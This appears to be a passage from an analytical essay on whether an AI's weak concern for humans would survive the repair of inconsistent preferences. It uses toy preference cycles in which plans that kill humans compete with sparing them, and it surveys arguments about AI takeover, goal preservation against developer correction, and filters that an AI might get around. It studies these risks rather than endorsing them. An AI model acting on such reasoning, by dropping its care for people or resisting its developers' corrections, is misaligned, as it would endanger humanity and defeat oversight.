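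In *Won’t AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, Yudkowsky and Soares consider how an AI would settle an inner conflict. A wise person torn between spite and harmony might choose harmony. An AI's conflicts would probably be stranger, and its other strange drives would settle them. For example, whatever leads a chatbot to inflame a user's psychosis might conflict with whatever leads it to make up facts. This is a plausible account of what decides which preference gives way when coherence alone doesn't. But nobody can use it to predict which one will give way without already knowing the AI's other drives.

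*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* argues that caring about humans in the right way is a narrow target. It rejects the idea that an AI with partly human values would give humans a proportionate share of the future. An AI that acts nicely 95% of the time need not be 95% nice. Even if an AI acquired a preference for "free people getting what they want" among millions of others, it argues, the others would probably distort that preference.

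### A small term and a link in a cycle

Whether pressure towards coherence threatens a weak pro-human preference depends on how that preference fits with the AI's other preferences. Suppose an AI's utility is its share of all available resources, plus a bonus of one hundred-millionth if humans survive. At the higher of Christiano's estimates, sparing humans means giving up a billionth of those resources. The bonus is ten times that amount, so the AI spares them. If the bonus were only a ten-billionth, the AI would kill them, but it would spare them if doing so meant giving up only a trillionth. In each case, its preferences contain no cycle, and the small size of the bonus doesn't let a trader exploit it.

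The AI with the larger bonus would also refuse to delete it, just as an agent with a repaired ranking would refuse to change that ranking. Without the bonus, it would kill humans, gaining a billionth but losing ten times as much by its present utility function. As AI Impacts points out, whether an agent is coherent depends on the preferences it has, and pressure towards coherence applies if those preferences are incoherent. A slight concern for humans doesn't make an otherwise consistent AI incoherent, so anyone who expects the concern to vanish needs a different mechanism.

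A pro-human preference that is part of a cycle can be reversed even if it is strong. An AI might be willing to give up a tenth of its resources to act on that preference and still reverse it, if its rule for breaking cycles ignored the strength of preferences. An AI with consistent preferences could keep a pro-human preference even if it would give up only a trillionth of its resources to act on it.

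This complicates Christiano's argument from messy preferences, because a mind with many varied preferences is more likely to have a kind one but also more likely to have cycles. Suppose a mind has 1,000 preferences, each with an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being kind. The chance that at least one is kind is 63%. If each kind preference then has a one-third chance of giving way in a cycle of its own, the chance that at least one survives falls to 49%. If each preference instead starts with a 1 in 100 chance of being kind, breaking the cycles makes almost no difference, and the chance that at least one kind preference survives is still about 99.9%.

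However, that calculation assumes that kind preferences survive or give way independently of one another. An AI that always dropped the weakest preference in a cycle might lose all its weak kind preferences for the same reason, in which case having many of them would give little protection.

The AI may also never repair its cycles. Grace imagines a machine that reliably tidies a house using a huge number of fixed reflexes, such as moving north when it is in the hallway. It never examines itself, and she sees no pressure on it to become more coherent. Joe Carlsmith, in a critique of the book written shortly before he joined the AI company Anthropic, doubts that coherence theorems reveal much about how real, more capable agents will behave. He thinks it matters how much an agent loses by being incoherent. Someone who wants to succeed in life usually gains more from charisma or energy than from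 being impossible to exploit with a set of bets. An AI might likewise gain more from doing other things than from looking for cycles.

### Humans, computing power and speed

Suppose an AI has such a cycle and eventually repairs it. It is choosing among three plans for an enormous construction project, and only one would leave humans alive. The other two differ in how much suffering they cause along the way.

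| Plan | Harm to humans | Computing power gained | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spare humans | Least | Least | Medium |
| Extra computing power | Medium | Most | Longest |
| Finish sooner | Most | Medium | Shortest |

If the AI prefers whichever plan wins on two of the three criteria, it prefers sparing humans to extra computing power, extra computing power to finishing sooner, and finishing sooner to sparing humans. The pro-human link is its preference for sparing humans over extra computing power. If it breaks the cycle by reversing one link, there are three possible results:

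| Link it reverses | Ranking it ends up with | Pro-human link |
|---|---|---|
| Sparing humans over computing power | Computing power, speed, humans | Lost |
| Computing power over speed | Speed, humans, computing power | Kept |
| Speed over sparing humans | Humans, computing power, speed | Kept |

The pro-human link survives in two of the three repairs, but sparing humans ranks first in only one. An AI with the ranking in the middle row would spare humans rather than gain extra computing power, but would kill them to finish sooner. Someone who tested only the pro-human link would find it intact and might wrongly conclude that humans were safe.

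If the AI stands by its earlier answers and considers the three pairs in random order, the pro-human preference has a two-in-three chance of surviving, but sparing humans has only a one-in-three chance of ranking first.

Weakest-link repair drops the weakest preference in the cycle. If that is the preference for sparing humans over taking extra computing power, sparing humans ends up last. But a weak pro-human preference need not be the weakest of the three. If Christiano is right that sparing humans takes very few resources, the preference for finishing sooner over sparing humans may be weaker still. Suppose the AI would give up a millionth of its resources to spare humans instead of taking the extra computing power, a thousandth to get the computing power instead of finishing sooner, and a billionth to finish sooner instead of sparing humans. It would then drop its preference for finishing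 sooner over sparing humans, and sparing humans would rank first.

If the AI's concern for humans were worth only a trillionth, it would give up that preference instead. So the outcome depends on whether the AI values human survival more than what it must give up to preserve it, much as with the small term in a consistent utility function. War could change the result by making speed far more valuable.

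The position is worse if the pro-human link conflicts with many other preferences. Suppose there are several plans like "finish sooner", each of which the AI ranks below extra computing power but above sparing humans. Every such plan adds a cycle that contains the pro-human link. If the AI stands by its earlier answers and the questions come in random order, the results are:

| Plans like "finish sooner" | Pro-human link survives | Sparing humans ranks first |
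|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 33% |
| 2 | 53% | 13% |
| 5 | 37% | 1.2% |
| 10 | 27% | 0.03% |

The last column falls so quickly because sparing humans ranks first only if the AI gives up its preference for the rival plan in every cycle. If the AI keeps the pro-human link, it must give up one of the other two links in each cycle, and either is equally likely to go. Each extra plan therefore halves the chance that sparing humans ranks first. An AI that prefers ten different plans to sparing humans was not very friendly to begin with, and the table shows how little keeping one pro-human link may help in such an AI. The percentages are not forecasts for real systems.

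### How much contingency can support

If small accidents decide which preferences survive, it is hard to be confident that an AI will keep some kindness or that it will lose all of it. Yudkowsky and Soares's remark about small twists in an AI's thoughts therefore doesn't support their pessimism by itself. Most of the support has to come from their claim that few forms of care would be good for humans, which would matter even if an AI's reflections always led to the same preferences.

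Not knowing how the AI will repair the cycle doesn't justify treating the possible results as equally likely, because the odds depend on how the results are counted. Counting the three single-link repairs equally gives sparing humans a one-in-three chance of ranking first. Treating "ranks first" and "doesn't rank first" as equally likely gives one in two. Counting all thirteen complete and transitive orderings of the plans equally gives 3 in 13, or 23%, because sparing humans is alone at the top in three of them. Nothing about the cycle makes one way of counting right. A better estimate would need evidence about the AI's repair rule, the strengths of its preferences and the order in which it considers them.

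Christiano has a different reply to the argument from contingency, in which Yudkowsky lists about ten accidents of human history that helped to make people kind, such as our need to trade favours and our habit of using empathy to understand others. Christiano points out that if ten separate factors each add some kindness, other minds will probably have helpful factors of their own, and the totals will vary less than if everything depended on one factor. That seems right about how much kindness a mind starts with, but it is less reassuring about repairing a preference cycle, because reversing one link can move an option from the top of a ranking to the bottom, and the other links don't average out the change.

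The same problem limits an argument of Grace's. Yudkowsky illustrated the fragility of human values by imagining a future designed without regard for boredom, in which the same perfect moment keeps repeating. Grace replies that a child drawing a face from memory might leave out the nose, but image models trained on real faces almost never do. The errors that training produces are usually small. But repairing a cycle can turn a small error into a large one. An AI could learn people's preferences almost perfectly, including one of their cycles, and then reverse a link that most people would have kept. Grace might answer that people also repair their cycles in different ways, so the AI's preferences could end up no further from your current ones than your own might have.

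Some researchers expect human reflection to be more predictable than an AI's. According to a questioner's summary, Oliver Habryka considers the route to superintelligence "path-dependent/fragile/tree-like", yet expects humans to end up in similar places and Claude, Anthropic's AI model, almost certainly to end up elsewhere. Habryka responded with reasons for trusting people, saying that they have good game-theoretic reasons to share the future with others who could have been in their place, that their instincts for fairness might extend to caring for others, and that much of the harm they have done came from scarcity.

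These reasons suggest that something steadies human reflection, so early accidents matter less. The researcher davidad is similarly hopeful about AI in *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*. He thinks current systems understand human values and can reflect well enough that we are probably "in the right basin", meaning that self-improvement would lead them towards a good result from many different starting points.

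Each picture could be right about different systems. An AI that already prefers sparing humans to every alternative will reach the same result in many different ways. But an AI with a cycle like the one above could break it in three ways, and general good sense might not determine which.

### Whether developers could influence the repair

Developers can't protect a pro-human link simply by training it first or last, because the better order depends on how the AI learns. An AI that treats its early lessons as settled is more likely to keep the link if it was trained first, but if later training tends to overwrite earlier training, the link should be trained last. Later training can also work against kindness, and Christiano accepts that an AI will eventually stop being kind if developers keep training it on cases where kindness is a serious liability.

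Developers would do better to prevent the cycle. In the example, they could train the AI to prefer sparing humans both to finishing sooner and to extra computing power. Sparing humans would then remain its first choice whatever the order of questions, because the AI would prefer nothing to it. This requires developers to anticipate the alternatives, and a very capable AI might invent a plan they had never thought of and prefer it to sparing humans, which could create a new cycle.

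Protecting a single preference may not be enough to make the AI rank sparing humans first. If the AI in the example can't reverse its preference for sparing humans over computing power, it still has to give up one of the other two. If its preference for computing power over speed is the weaker one, it ends up ranking speed first and sparing humans second. To prevent this, its developers would also have to remove its preference for speed over sparing humans.

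Some developers now write down the values they want a model to have. *Constitutional AI Alignment* describes Anthropic's roughly 22,000-word document for Claude and warns that if such a document contradicts itself, a smart enough model will eventually have to resolve the contradiction and will have some freedom in how it does so. Developers could look for contradictions in advance, or write a repair rule that states which principle should give way, though the model might not follow it.

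Carlsmith suggests relying less on what an AI wants for the distant future and more on what it refuses to do. The AI could use honesty or obedience to its instructions as a filter, rejecting any plan that fails and choosing among the rest on other grounds. In the example, a filter against killing humans would eliminate the plans that offer extra computing power and an earlier finish before the AI compared them. The AI would still have cyclic preferences, but they wouldn't affect its choice.

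Carlsmith thinks a filter can also work even if the AI's concepts differ somewhat from ours. An image model can recognise cats reliably without sharing our exact idea of a cat, but any difference matters more if its task is to make the most catlike image possible. He sees problems with filters too. A stronger motive could override a filter with too little weight, while a filter with too much could make the AI too cautious to be useful. The AI might also find a harmful plan that passes the filter, such as a way to take over the world without lying.

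Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that early success of this kind would last. They write in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that an AI might undo its developers' progress "in an afternoon" once it reflected and realised that, on balance, it would rather have other goals.

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that an AI will tend to want to keep its goals, so one that wanted to bake cheesecakes 300 metres tall would choose to go on wanting to. By the same argument, an AI that ranked sparing humans first would keep that ranking. Their warning applies best to a pro-human preference that developers have protected against the AI's other preferences. An AI reflecting on all its preferences might see the protection as a flaw, so developers would also need the AI to approve of it. Yudkowsky and Soares think this would be no easier, because an AI that doesn't care about human welfare probably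 won't want to care about it.

Another participant in the dispute suggested that humans would make deals and binding commitments before they finished reflecting, so preferences that wouldn't survive reflection could still shape the future. Similarly, an AI that promised to spare humans might keep its promise even after losing the preference that led to it, but only if it couldn't later undo the commitment.

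### Losing the preference without a cycle

A weak pro-human preference can fail even in an AI that has never had a preference cycle, because a stronger preference may outweigh it. People spend some money on animal welfare and far more on meat. An AI could likewise have a real but slight concern for humans and a much stronger desire to turn the Earth into a data centre.

Competition could also make weak pro-human preferences rare, even if no individual AI gives them up. This may happen if AIs build new AIs and the ones that spend nothing on humans grow faster. Christiano thinks the selection pressure against such small amounts of kindness is trivial, but this is less plausible in a war where a few days' delay could mean defeat than it is in peacetime.

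The AI's concepts may change while its preferences stay the same. Someone from a premodern society might be puzzled to learn that people in the future would do nothing for the gods in the sky. Most modern people don't feel that they have abandoned a value, because they no longer think "gods" refers to anything real. One commenter expects an AI to give up its concepts of a person and of what people want in a similar way as it learns more. Another replied that concern for weaker beings might guide how the AI revises those concepts. The same danger applies to values other than kindness. Carlsmith worries that if an AI defined lying in terms of one theory of the world and then adopted a better theory, its rule against lying might no longer apply to the same acts.

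A preference can also look right in training and turn out badly when the AI has more options. Yudkowsky now considers this more likely than a near miss in which an AI values almost everything that humans do. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Soares give several illustrations, which they don't offer as predictions. An AI might grant every wish until someone wished for humanity's destruction. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. Or it might decide that all animals count almost equally and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals.

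Christiano finds this too pessimistic. Ordinary kindness involves noticing when those you are trying to help dislike what you are doing, and then trying something else. He thinks an AI with even a little of this kindness would consult people, learn that they didn't want to die, and not kill them.

Soares replies that the people might not object. Their preferences aren't very consistent, so they could approve of every step and still arrive somewhere they would have rejected at the start. This could happen to people with a preference cycle even if the AI charged them nothing. An AI that wanted to prevent it would have to decide which of their preferences to override, and it couldn't decide that just from wanting to give people what they want.
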